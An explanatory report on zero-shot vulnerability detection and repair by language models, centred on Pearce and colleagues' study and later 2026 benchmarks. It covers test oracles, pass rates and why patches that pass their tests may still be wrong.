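# Zero-shot vulnerability detection and repair by GPT-style language models: what published tests show

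## What are the models asked to do, and how are they scored?

In zero-shot vulnerability detection and repair, a general-purpose language model is used to find or fix security flaws in source code without first being trained for these tasks. GPT-style models have learned from very large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text they receive (the prompt). If the prompt contains code and a question about whether it is safe, the continuation is a verdict, and if it contains code and a bug report, the continuation can be a corrected version. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021) was the first evaluation of zero-shot security fixes, and researchers have since moved from short programs to whole software projects.

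Scores depend heavily on how the test is set up, so interpreting them requires knowing what the model received, what it had to produce, and what counted as correct. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) graded the same patches in two ways. The three best systems passed more than 97% of the tasks under a simple check and roughly half under a stricter one.

### A small vulnerability

The function below, simplified from an example in MITRE's *CWE-129*, returns the value at a given position in a list of numbers.

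```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len) {
        return array[index];
    }
    return -1;
}
```

Valid positions run from 0 to `len - 1`. The check rejects positions that are too large but accepts negative ones, so a call with index −1 reads whatever is stored just before the list, which may be data the caller has no right to see. The fix is to add the missing lower bound: `if (index >= 0 && index < len)`.

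Whether this mistake is a vulnerability depends on the rest of the program. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and they advise against counting conditions that have no security impact. The function is vulnerable if an outsider can choose `index`, for example through a network message, but merely fragile if every caller checks the number first. Neither a person nor a model can tell which is the case from these six lines alone.

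The names for flaws come from two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, each with a number and, as MITRE's *New to CWE* explains, a description, code examples and possible remedies. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has an entry for each publicly known flaw in a particular product, with a number assigned by a software supplier or other authorised organisation. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* makes the same distinction between SQL injection, which has a CWE number, and a single SQL injection flaw in one product, which gets a CVE number once it is public.

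CWE labels overlap. MITRE uses the function above to illustrate both CWE-129 (improper validation of an array index) and CWE-839 (a range comparison without a minimum check). MITRE classes the result as a read before the start of a buffer (CWE-127) in the CWE-129 entry, but as an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) in the CWE-839 entry. A test that accepts only one of these four labels would reject some defensible answers.

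### Detection, localisation and repair

Detection means deciding whether code contains a vulnerability, and ideally where and why. In the simplest test, the model receives a piece of code, often a single function, and answers yes or no. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) covers 227 studies. Of these, 156 used the yes-or-no test, 90 had the model identify the type of weakness, and 27 tested for one named type at a time; some studies did more than one of these. Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but they are weak evidence of understanding. A model could flag `get_value` simply because C code that handles raw arrays is often unsafe, and be marked correct without identifying the missing lower bound.

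In localisation, the model has to find the cause of a flaw. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes this as identifying the responsible function, statement or line, and as the bridge between detection and repair. In the toy case the faulty check is one line above the bad read, but in real programs the cause can be much farther from the failure. Shen and colleagues discuss a flaw in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language, where the program crashes in the component that executes compiled code. The mistake is in the compiler, which compares a count of arguments with the wrong constant and so fails to pack the arguments in the form the other component expects. A crash report shows where the program crashed but doesn't identify the mistake in the compiler. The model may start from such a report or from the source files alone.

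Repair means changing the code so that the vulnerability is gone and the program still does its job. Even MITRE's textbook example needs more than the missing lower bound, because the error branch in the original version prints the value at the rejected position. Adding only the lower bound would move the bad read to that branch.

What the model has to work from varies a great deal between repair tests. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, compared eight recent benchmarks on this point:

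- PatchBench supplies an input that triggers the flaw, together with the crash report.
- PatchEval supplies a description of the vulnerability, LiveCVEBench a bug report, and Vul4Py the CVE with hints about the file and line.
- SecProbe supplies a specification of what the software should do.
- ZeroDayBench varies the information over five levels.
- CWE-bench supplies the project and a description of the threats it faces, but not the type of weakness, its location or the number of vulnerable places.
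- CyberGym-E2E, in its full setting, supplies no information about the flaw.

Other designs fall in between. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives the model the relevant source files and requires it to both find the flaw and write the patch; the best model scored about 22%. *ExploreRepair* (2026) provides the whole project and a hint about the flaw's location, but removes triggering inputs, reference patches and grading scripts.

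A model's repair score when it is given a crash log is poor evidence of how well it finds flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on the same 920 vulnerabilities. When given a triggering input and a crash log, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a passing patch for 87.1% of them. This fell to 65.9% when it had to discover a flaw, build an input that triggers it and then write the patch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell much further, from 84.1% to 37.9%, partly because of a $10 spending limit per task. Without the limit, it reached 62.6% on the full task. The full task also gives credit for patching any genuine flaw, and GPT-5.4's patches stopped the crash that the researchers had in mind in only 22.2% of cases.

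### What "zero-shot" means now

The usual definitions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. In zero-shot use, the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds several examples to the prompt, such as other functions marked "vulnerable" or "safe". Neither method changes the model's internal weights. In fine-tuning, developers adjust those weights by training the model further on examples of the task, which produces a specialised model.

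A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, but it can still be elaborate. The *Systematic Literature Review* describes researchers who replaced "vulnerable" with "buggy" or "insecure", added CWE descriptions, or told the model to act as a vulnerability detection system.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search a project, open files, edit code, compile the program, run the tests and try again based on the output. The harness is the software around the model in a test, which sets its prompt, tools, permissions and time limits and scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test. It also notes that a score for "an agent" measures the model and its harness together.

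The harness can affect scores considerably. Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an earlier set of 615 tasks. When given the triggering input, it patched 77.4% of the flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 68.9% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. On the full task, it scored 10.6% in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. They attributed the difference partly to how code was read, since OpenHands loaded entire files while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. The effect was smaller in *SecProbe* (2026), which reports 25.21% and 26.06% for GPT-5.6 Sol under two harnesses and found that the choice of harness changed absolute scores but not the broad ranking of models.

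Most tests published in 2026 use agents, so "zero-shot" now means only that the model had no task-specific training, not that it answered a single prompt. One agent that Shi and colleagues followed took 23 steps to construct an input that triggered a flaw, and CWE-bench limits each attempt to an hour. Differences between such results and one-prompt results from 2021 therefore reflect changes in both the models and the test conditions.

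### The checks behind a score

A test's oracle is the check that decides whether an answer is right. For detection, it is usually a label attached to each piece of code in advance. For repair, researchers mostly combine several tools that each check a different part of the problem.

A static analyser, such as CodeQL, checks code for flaws without running it. It could flag `get_value` even if nobody thought to test a negative index. MITRE rates this approach as highly effective for array-index errors, but warns that analysers generally ignore the environment in which a program runs, so users struggle to tell which warnings matter. An analyser can also flag safe code or miss a vulnerability.

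A sanitizer detects errors while the program runs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the best-known example, adds checks at compile time that catch reads and writes outside an array, uses of memory after the program has released it, and similar errors. It typically halves the program's speed. It reports the bad read when `get_value` is called with −1, but reports nothing when the function is called with 2, whether or not the code has the flaw. Pearce and colleagues note that a sanitizer, unlike static analysis, needs an input that triggers the bug.

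An input that triggers a flaw is called a proof of concept, or PoC. Many PoCs come from fuzzing, in which one program feeds another large numbers of random, awkward inputs until something breaks. A PoC that crashes the original code is strong evidence that the flaw is real. If the crash disappears after a patch, that shows only that this particular input has become harmless. For example, a patch to `get_value` that rejects only −1 would pass the test but still let −2 through.

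Sanitizers also miss some bugs whatever input the program is given. MITRE gives the example of a shopping cart that rejects orders of more than ten items but accepts an order for −3 and credits the customer with money. The missing lower bound is the same mistake as before, but it doesn't corrupt memory, so a sanitizer reports nothing. Shi and colleagues list logic errors, injection flaws, concurrency bugs and web security problems among the bugs that need a different oracle.

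A repair must also leave the program's normal behaviour unchanged, which regression tests check by running the program on ordinary tasks. Without them, a patch that made `get_value` return −1 every time would look like a success. Regression tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and the vulnerable version of a program usually passes them, or the developers would have caught the flaw earlier.

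Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define their combined oracle as *R* = *S* × *F*, where *S* is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits for the target vulnerabilities and *F* is 1 if the functionality tests still pass. Each is 0 otherwise, so a patch scores only if it does both. A patch that passes can still be wrong, because the exploit inputs and tests may miss some faults.

Many repair tests allow several attempts because an agent may succeed on one and fail on the next. In CWE-bench, pass@1 is the average share of attempts that pass, and pass@4 is the share of tasks on which at least one of four attempts passes. Pass@4 is always at least as high as pass@1, but a tool with a high pass@4 is useful only if someone can tell which of the four patches is good. Succeeding on every attempt is harder than succeeding at least once. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per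 attempt has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### Precision, recall, false positive rate and F1

Detection scores come from counting answers. Suppose a model examines 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable:

| | Answer: vulnerable | Answer: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Code is vulnerable (50) | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Code is safe (950) | 95 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

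Four measures follow from the table:

- Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real: TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 135, about 30%.
- Recall, the share of real flaws that the model reports: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%.
- False positive rate, the share of safe samples that the model flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 95 / 950 = 10%.
- F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), about 43%.

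Seven out of ten warnings here are false, even though the false positive rate is only 10%, because safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 19 to 1. If the same model were tested on 50 vulnerable and 50 safe functions, its recall and false positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would rise to 89% and its F1 to 84%. On that balanced set, a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, but its false positive rate would also be 100%. Accuracy instead favors a program that always answers "safe". On the original 1,000 functions, such a program would be right 95% of the time, while the model is right 89.5% of the time.

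## What did the 2023 zero-shot repair study do and find?

*Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* tested whether language models could fix security flaws that other tools had already found. Pearce and colleagues released a preprint in December 2021 and published the final version at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They collected about 88,000 candidate patches for three sets of vulnerable code: short programs written by a model, short programs they wrote themselves, and real open-source software. At least one patch passed the tests for every hand-written program and for 8 of the 12 real flaws. Most patches failed, however, and only about 5% of those for the real software passed.

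The study tested repair but not detection. In the short programs, the static analyser CodeQL had already found and named the flaw. In the real software, a sanitizer reported the error, and the researchers took the error's location from the project developers' own patch. The results therefore apply to a model that has been told where to write the fix.

### The models and the test loop

Three of the seven models, code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, were versions of OpenAI's Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on most of the open-source code on GitHub. Two were Jurassic-1 models from the company AI21, j1-large with 7.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and j1-jumbo with 178 billion. The researchers could use these five only over the internet and could not inspect them. They ran the other two, PolyCoder and gpt2-csrc, on their own machines. They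 had trained gpt2-csrc, which has 774 million parameters, on C and C++ code from the 10,000 most popular packages for Debian, a version of Linux, so they could check whether that data already contained a fix.

All seven models worked by continuing a text, so a request for a repair had to look like an unfinished source file. Each attempt went through the same loop:

1. A tool reports a flaw in the program.
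2. A script combines the program and the report into a prompt that stops where the repaired code should begin.
3. The model continues the text.
4. The script grafts the continuation into the original file in place of the vulnerable code.
5. The script compiles the result and runs functional tests and a security test.

Pearce and colleagues called a patch valid if it compiled and counted it as a repair only if it passed both kinds of test. The model, unlike an agent, got no feedback on its patches and could not revise them.

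### Flaws that Codex wrote itself

For the first stage, the researchers needed many examples of the same flaw, so they had Codex write 500 programs for each of two tasks. One task was a C function that multiplies two decimal numbers and returns the product as text. Its typical flaw is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The other was a Python web page that removes an email address from a subscription list. The danger there is SQL injection (CWE-89), in which text typed by a visitor becomes part of a database command. Only 22 of the C programs worked and were safe, compared with 468 of the Python programs. The researchers took 95 C programs and 22 Python programs, 117 in all, from those that worked but contained the flaw.

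In a typical C program, Codex had reserved 16 bytes for text that can run to 318 characters. CodeQL's warning gave both numbers, and the repair prompt included the warning and the faulty function. The researchers then requested 500 patches for each program, 58,500 in total, using 25 combinations of two settings, with five values for each. *Temperature* controls how readily a model picks unlikely words or symbols. *Top_p* restricts the choice to the most likely candidates, up to a chosen total probability.

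Of the 22,034 valid C patches, 491 were repairs (2.2%). In Python, 3,197 of 10,796 valid patches were repairs (29.6%), for a total of 3,688 across both languages. In C, 89% of the valid patches did the multiplication correctly but still had the flaw, even though the prompt included the text's maximum length. Codex had done better when it wrote the same functions from scratch, without a bug report or faulty code in the prompt. About 5% of its compiling C programs and 94% of its Python programs were safe and working. Pearce and colleagues took this as a sign that the wording of the repair prompt needed a closer look.

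The researchers found no single best setting in the sweep. Higher temperatures improved results on the C flaw but worsened them on the SQL injection. For the software tests that followed, they fixed top_p at 1 and spread their requests evenly over the five temperatures from 0 to 1.

### Seven hand-written programs and five prompts

In the second stage, the researchers wrote seven vulnerable programs of 14 to 49 lines, each with a different one of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. One is nearly identical to `get_value` and lacks the same lower bound. The others include a web page open to cross-site scripting, a C program that uses memory after releasing it, and another that creates a secret file without restricting who may read it.

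The researchers tried five prompt templates, which differ in how much they reveal about the flaw, and later added two variants for the real software. The percentages below are the share of valid patches that were repairs, across all models.

| Template | What replaces the vulnerable code in the prompt | Hand-written programs | Real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| n.h. ("no help") | Nothing | 40.2% | 15.7% |
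| s.1 | A comment: "bugfix: fixed [error name]" | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| s.2 | A comment: "fixed [error name] bug" | 38.7% | 21.5% |
| c. | The error name, the vulnerable code turned into a comment, "FIXED:", and the first token of the old code | 49.4% | 12.7% |
| c.m. | As c., with the tool's message | 52.5% | not used |
| c.a. | As c., in the other comment style of C | not used | 11.0% |
| c.n. | As c.a., without the first token | not used | 15.0% |

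Applied to `get_value`, template c. would give a prompt like this one, which the model has to continue after the last word:

```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    // BUG: out-of-bounds read
    // if (index < len) {
    //     return array[index];
    // }
    // return -1;
    // FIXED:
    if
```

The first three templates hide the faulty code entirely, so the model writes the missing part from the rest of the file instead of editing the original. The result measures whether the model writes that part safely.

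The models produced 2,796 repairs from 10,000 requests, with at least one for each of the seven programs. One repair per program is a lenient standard, since each program received 1,250 or 1,500 attempts. The three Codex models produced 2,514 of the repairs. Pearce and colleagues suggested that Codex handled the comments better because GPT-3, the model it was derived from, was also trained on English text.

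The more informative templates did better on average, but results for individual programs went in opposite directions. The cross-site scripting program (CWE-79) greets a visitor by name. When the prompt hid the old code, the Codex models repaired it in 2 of 415 valid patches. When the prompt showed the old code, they repaired it in 243 of 292, or 83%. The functional test required the greeting to be inside HTML paragraph tags. Deleting the old line removed the file's only mention of those tags, so the models wrote safe greetings in the wrong format.

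For CWE-20 (improper input validation), the effect was reversed. This program is meant to redirect visitors only to addresses under a given domain, but its check also accepts a lookalike such as `compromised-example.com`. The Codex models fixed the flaw in 62% of valid patches when the prompt left out the faulty check and in 4% when the prompt included it. The most likely explanation is that the models copied the check, since models that continue text tend to repeat what is in the prompt, and this check looks reasonable. The totals for all seven programs are consistent with this explanation. Each template that hid the code produced between 94 and 126 patches that worked but were still vulnerable, while c. produced 475 and c.m. produced 414.

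Adding CodeQL's message did not always help. On the program that resembles `get_value`, code-davinci-002 succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts with template c, but in 13 of 50 when the researchers added the message.

A short side experiment tested two circuits written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The circuits were 14 and 17 lines long, and their flaws were a security lock that had the wrong state after a reset or could be overridden in debugging mode. The models mostly did better with less context. On one circuit, code-cushman-001 was right in 231 of 242 valid attempts when the prompt did not mention the flaw, and in 2 of 245 when it included the faulty code and the error message. Code-davinci-002 was the exception. On the same circuit, it produced hardly any valid code until the prompt included the faulty version, and then it was right in 225 of 247 attempts. Pearce and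 colleagues thought that the circuits were so simple that a correct version was more probable than a flawed one, so a model tended to write the correct version without extra context.

### Twelve real vulnerabilities

The last stage covered 12 known flaws in three widely used C libraries: seven in Libtiff and two in libjpeg-turbo, which process images, and three in libxml2, which reads XML files. All came from a collection assembled for ExtractFix, an earlier repair tool. The researchers chose flaws for which they could find an input that triggered the flaw, a developers' patch confined to one file, and a reasonably thorough set of regression tests. A model's patch passed if the regression tests succeeded and the triggering input no longer caused a sanitizer error.

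Some files were too long for the models. libxml2's parser has more than 15,000 lines, while code-cushman-001 could handle only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters, for the prompt and its answer together. The script therefore built a shorter prompt containing the file's defined constants, followed by the code from the start of the vulnerable function to the line where the developers had made their change. If the prompt was still too long, the script cut lines from the top.

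Inserting the model's answer back into the original code was also tricky, because a model doesn't reliably stop at the end of a fix. The script searched for at least 30 consecutive characters of the model's text that matched the original code after the flaw, and joined the two there. If it found none, it accepted shorter matches, down to five characters. If nothing matched, it inserted everything up to the model's last complete line.

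A Libtiff flaw, labelled EF01 in the collection, illustrates the process. A loop in the program `tiffcrop` reads one part of an image per pass into a fixed number of slots, but it takes the number of passes from the image file, so a malicious file can make it run past the last slot. Code-cushman-001 continued the prompt with a loop that also stops at `MAX_SAMPLES`, the number of slots, and then reproduced the original lines that came after the loop. The script matched those lines to the original code and discarded the rest of the model's output. The resulting patch works the same way as the developers' fix.

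The test used six models and left out j1-jumbo because of AI21's usage limits. Of about 19,600 patches, roughly a third compiled and 982 passed. Eight of the 12 flaws had at least one passing patch. The preprint, which covered fewer models, reported 7 of 12, and many later references to "58%" come from that count. The two versions also differ on which flaws the models could repair. One Libtiff flaw had as many as 40 passing patches out of 50 in the preprint but none in the final version, while two others went from none to more than 150 each.

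The short templates, which had lagged on the hand-written programs, now had the highest repair rates among patches that compiled. Pearce and colleagues offered two possible reasons: sanitizer messages may be less useful than CodeQL's, or a longer program may already contain enough context. Templates that showed the old code produced far more patches that compiled. As a share of all patches requested, one of these templates, c.n., had a higher repair rate than the short template s.1 (6.1% against 5.4%).

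Code-davinci-002 produced the most passing patches, 381, but the small gpt2-csrc came a surprising second with 171, ahead of both other Codex models. The researchers searched gpt2-csrc's training data for the correct fixes it had produced and found the one for EF01. This overlap between training data and test answers, called contamination, doesn't prove that the model recited the fix, but it means that a pass on EF01 is not good evidence that the model can repair unfamiliar code. Pearce and colleagues suspected that the commercial models had benefited in the same way. Nobody outside the companies could check, but the flaws date from 2012 to 2018, and developers had published the fixes years before Codex appeared.

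### The comparison with ExtractFix

ExtractFix produced passing repairs for 10 of the same 12 flaws. *Beyond Tests* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presented the tool, which contains no language model. ExtractFix works in four steps, by logical deduction from a single input that crashes the program.

The main example in *Beyond Tests* is a bug in the GNU core utilities, where a function fills a block of memory by copying a pattern in ever larger pieces. If the block is 13 bytes long, the last copy overlaps its own source, which the copying function does not allow. ExtractFix first turns the crash into a condition that must hold at that point for every input, here `size <= 2*i`, where `i` is the number of bytes already filled. Next it traces which earlier statements influence the crashing line and ranks them as places for a fix. It then works backwards from the crash to calculate what must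 be true at the chosen place for the condition to hold later. Finally, it searches for a small code change that guarantees this, using a solver to look for inputs that would break each candidate. In this example it replaces `i < size / 2` with `i <= size / 2`, as the developers did.

An older tool, Fix2Fit, relied on tests and proposed adding the special case `i == 6`. This patch prevents the crash at 13 bytes but not the one at 7. Gao and colleagues designed ExtractFix to avoid such patches, which work for the known input and little else.

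Gao and colleagues tested ExtractFix on 30 real vulnerabilities. It produced 24 patches, and they judged 16 of these equivalent to the developers' fix. They labelled the other eight "plausible", meaning the patch removed only part of the vulnerability or changed the program's behaviour in a different way from the developers' patch. The table combines their labels with the number of passing patches that Pearce and colleagues obtained for each of the 12 flaws.

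| Flaw | Library | Passing patches from language models | ExtractFix's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF09 (CVE-2016-3623) | Libtiff | 290 | Equivalent |
| EF17 (CVE-2012-5134) | libxml2 | 193 | Equivalent |
| EF01 (CVE-2016-5321) | Libtiff | 166 | Equivalent |
| EF10 (CVE-2017-7595) | Libtiff | 157 | Equivalent |
| EF08 (CVE-2017-7601) | Libtiff | 155 | Plausible |
| EF15 (CVE-2016-1838) | libxml2 | 10 | Plausible |
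| EF20 (CVE-2018-19664) | libjpeg-turbo | 6 | None |
| EF07 (CVE-2016-10094) | Libtiff | 5 | Plausible |
| EF02-1 (CVE-2014-8128) | Libtiff | 0 | Equivalent |
| EF02-2 (CVE-2014-8128) | Libtiff | 0 | None |
| EF18 (CVE-2017-5969) | libxml2 | 0 | Equivalent |
| EF22 (CVE-2012-2806) | libjpeg-turbo | 0 | Equivalent |

The scores of eight and ten are not directly comparable. ExtractFix had to find where to apply its fix, whereas the language models were given that location from the developers' patch. ExtractFix also proposed only one patch per flaw, while the models had well over a thousand attempts at each. On the other hand, the flaws came from ExtractFix's own benchmark, which Gao and colleagues had limited to the types of error that their tool supports. The language models needed no templates for those error types, and they produced passing patches for EF20, where ExtractFix had failed.

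The four flaws with no passing patch were hard in different ways. The developers fixed both EF02 flaws by adding code, so the models had no faulty line to rewrite. One of those fixes is a single line that exits a loop after 256 rows. The lack of a faulty line doesn't fully explain the failures, because the developers also fixed EF08 and EF10 by adding code, and the models produced more than 150 passing patches for each. EF18 needed a comparatively long patch that removes 10 lines and adds 14. The fix for EF22 is short but intricate, and changes the limits of two nested loops.

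### What the researchers saw when they read the patches

Pearce and colleagues also checked some of the passing patches by hand. For each model and flaw, they took the passing patch with the highest model confidence and compared it with the developers' version. They judged 14 of the 38 patches they inspected to be reasonable or better. None of the patches they inspected for EF08 or EF15 was reasonable, so at most six of the 12 flaws had a credible repair.

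EF09 shows how a bad patch can pass. The Libtiff program `rgb2ycbcr` has options for the horizontal (`-h`) and vertical (`-v`) sampling factors, and it divides by zero if the user sets either to 0. Gao and colleagues list a one-line repair from ExtractFix for the vertical factor that stops when the value is zero. Gpt2-csrc instead removed the `-v` option and made `-h` print the help text. This eliminated the crash, but users could no longer set either factor. The patch still counted as a success because Libtiff's test suite doesn't exercise those options.

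EF08 involves a subtler difficulty, which ExtractFix also had. Libtiff calculates a power of two from the bits per sample given in the image file, and the result overflows if that number is too large. The developers decided to reject anything above 16, a limit that neither a crash nor a sanitizer report reveals. ExtractFix worked only from the overflow and rejected values from 63 upwards, so its patch prevents the overflow but still accepts images that the developers wanted to refuse. Later researchers have measured how often patches fail in this way by running the developers' own tests for a fix.

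### How 5% and 8 of 12 describe the same data

The study's two headline figures for real software measure different things, so they seem to contradict each other. The first is the share of patches that passed, which was 982 of about 19,600, or 5%. The second is the number of flaws repaired, where a flaw is "repaired" if any patch for it passed, so EF07 with 5 passing patches counts the same as EF09 with 290.

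Many weak attempts can add up to a high chance of at least one success. If a single attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Pearce and colleagues requested 50 patches per prompt from most models. If each patch independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the 50 works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A model whose patches fail 19 times out of 20 would then repair about 11 of 12 flaws.

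The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 5% chance of success and that attempts are independent, but neither assumption holds here. Each real flaw received about 1,650 attempts (EF15 somewhat fewer). If each attempt had a 5% chance, a flaw would almost certainly get at least one passing patch, but four flaws, a third of the list, got none. The success rate was nearly 18% for EF09 and 0.3% for EF07.

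*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a version of the formula for problems of unequal difficulty, which calculates the chance of success for each problem and then averages them. Applied to the pass rates of the 12 flaws, it predicts that 50 attempts per flaw would repair between five and six of them. Even this estimate is too high, because attempts at the same flaw resemble one another. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely continuation, so its ten attempts at that setting are nearly identical. Repeating a prompt also doesn't supply information the prompt lacks, as with the CWE-79 greetings.

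Good patches also have to be identified, which *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) treats as a separate problem from producing them. On mathematics questions, common methods for choosing among a model's answers stopped improving before 100 samples, although the samples almost always included a correct answer. The repair study used tests to select patches, and the researchers then rejected many of the patches that passed.

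*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates the chance of ending up with a correct answer as the chance that at least one answer passes the check, multiplied by the share of passing answers that are correct. For a rough example, suppose that 5% of patches pass and that 14 in 38 of those are reasonable, as in the hand-checked sample. The chance of getting a reasonable patch from 50 attempts is then 0.92 × 0.37, or 34%. More attempts make it more likely that some patch passes, but they don't change the share of passing patches that are reasonable, so the result never exceeds 37%. Only a stricter check or a person who reads the patches can raise that limit.

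### The limits that the researchers stated

Pearce and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations. They described regression tests as a weak proxy for correctness and cited GenProg, an earlier repair program credited with fixing 55 bugs, of which only two fixes survived stricter testing. They cautioned that their own patches were "successful" only by the study's definition. They also tested a narrow range of flaws because models of the time could not process several files at once, though they cited earlier evidence that security patches tend to be short and local.

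The preprint concludes that general-purpose models could produce security fixes without special training if the prompt was carefully built. The researchers were "pleasantly surprised" by the quality of the results on short programs, but they did not expect the models to displace specialised repair tools yet. A complete system would still need a way to locate the flaw and better tests for the patch. They also doubted that many developers could query a group of models for each bug in their daily work.

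## When does a patch that passes its tests count as a fix?

A correct fix removes the vulnerability and keeps the behaviour the developers intended. No set of tests covers every input, so researchers judge patches with a series of checks, each stricter and usually more work than the last. Many repair studies use only the early checks, which is how unreasonable patches passed in the study by Pearce and colleagues.

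Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, graded patches with four automatic checks. They rebuilt the program, ran the PoC ten times because some flaws cause a crash only occasionally, ran the project's existing regression tests, and then ran the developer's test. Expert review can follow as a fifth check.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
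|---|---|---|
| Build | The patched program compiles | Anything about how it behaves |
| PoC | The known input no longer causes the crash | Similar inputs may still cause it, or the patch may have disabled the feature |
| Regression tests | Behaviour that the old tests cover is unchanged | The old tests may not reach the code around the flaw |
| Developer's test | The program gives the result its developers expected on the tested inputs | Other inputs may fail, and the test may reject a valid fix of a different design |
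| Expert review | A reader believes the patch removes the cause | Readers make mistakes and disagree |

Developers of well-kept projects often add a test when they fix a bug. They usually start from the input that caused the crash and specify what the program should do with it. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Python, in which the PoC crashes the interpreter by calling a function with an invalid argument. The developer's test makes the same call and requires Python to raise a particular type of error. A patch that avoids the crash by silently ignoring the call would pass the PoC check but fail this test.

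### Two patches for one PHP bug

The `range()` function in the programming language PHP returns a list of the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, '0')` mixes a number with a digit in quotation marks. PHP treats both endpoints as numbers in this case, so the call should return a list that counts down from 9.9 to 0.9. Instead, it crashed PHP. The developers fixed the bug, GH-13094, in version 8.3.3.

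The faulty code, in simplified form, looks like this:

```c
if (start >= TEXT || end >= TEXT) {   // TEXT is 6
    if (start + end < 12)             // is this a mixture?
        goto numbers;
    read_both_as_text();
}
```

Here `start` and `end` are codes for the type of each endpoint, with 5 for a decimal number and 6 for ordinary text. The inner check is meant to send every mixture of number and text to the part of the function that handles numbers, but it does so only if the two codes add up to less than 12. The function gives a quoted single digit code 7, so adding the decimal number's 5 makes exactly 12. PHP therefore treats 9.9 as text and reads from an invalid place in memory.

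Code 7 normally stands for an array, and Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`. That call is invalid, since PHP now rejects arrays in `range()` with a type error. But the bug's title in the release notes, as reprinted by Linux Compatible, gives the call as `range(9.9, '0')`, so the input that crashed PHP was one that PHP should accept.

PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check, so the function now handles both endpoints as numbers if either code is below 6. An automated repair system kept the sum and added a check just before the function reads the endpoints as text. That check stops the function with an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches prevent the crash and pass PHP's old tests. The developers' test runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the output with the ten expected numbers. The developers' patch passes this test, but the automated patch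 fails with an error that the first argument must be a valid string.

Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. That is too strong for the PHP example, where the automated patch removes the memory error but makes a valid call end in an error message. The description fits the mruby flaw better. Shen and colleagues found that an agent guarded one routine against the crash but left others exposed to the same mistake. A patch can fail a developer's test because the program is still vulnerable or because the patch broke something, and the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

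### How often does the developer's test change the verdict?

Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. For each one, the developers had added a test with the fix. The researchers ran three repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and gave every combination five attempts per vulnerability. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the old tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developer's test. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, up to 30 attempts produced patches that passed those two checks but none that passed the developer's test. More attempts would probably not have helped much with these vulnerabilities.

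The researchers then read the 1,250 rejected patches. They judged that 680 were in the right place but broke the program's specification, as in the PHP case. Another 515 changed a different function than the developers had, often one close to the crash but far from its cause. They attributed the remaining 55 to poor coding practice. One of these checked for an arithmetic overflow with a comparison that relied on the overflow, and a C++ compiler is allowed to delete such a comparison.

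Le and colleagues asked whether newer models close this gap. Their 112 bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) come from 84 open-source projects. They kept a bug only if the developers' patch passed all four checks. An agent in the open-source harness OpenCode received a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but no PoC.

| Model | Passes PoC | Passes old tests | Passes developer's test | Stops the PoC but fails the developer's test |
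|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 patches (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 patches (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 patches (32.7%) |

The regression tests hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones. Sonnet 4.0 failed to stop the crash in 25 cases, but only three of its 112 patches failed these tests.

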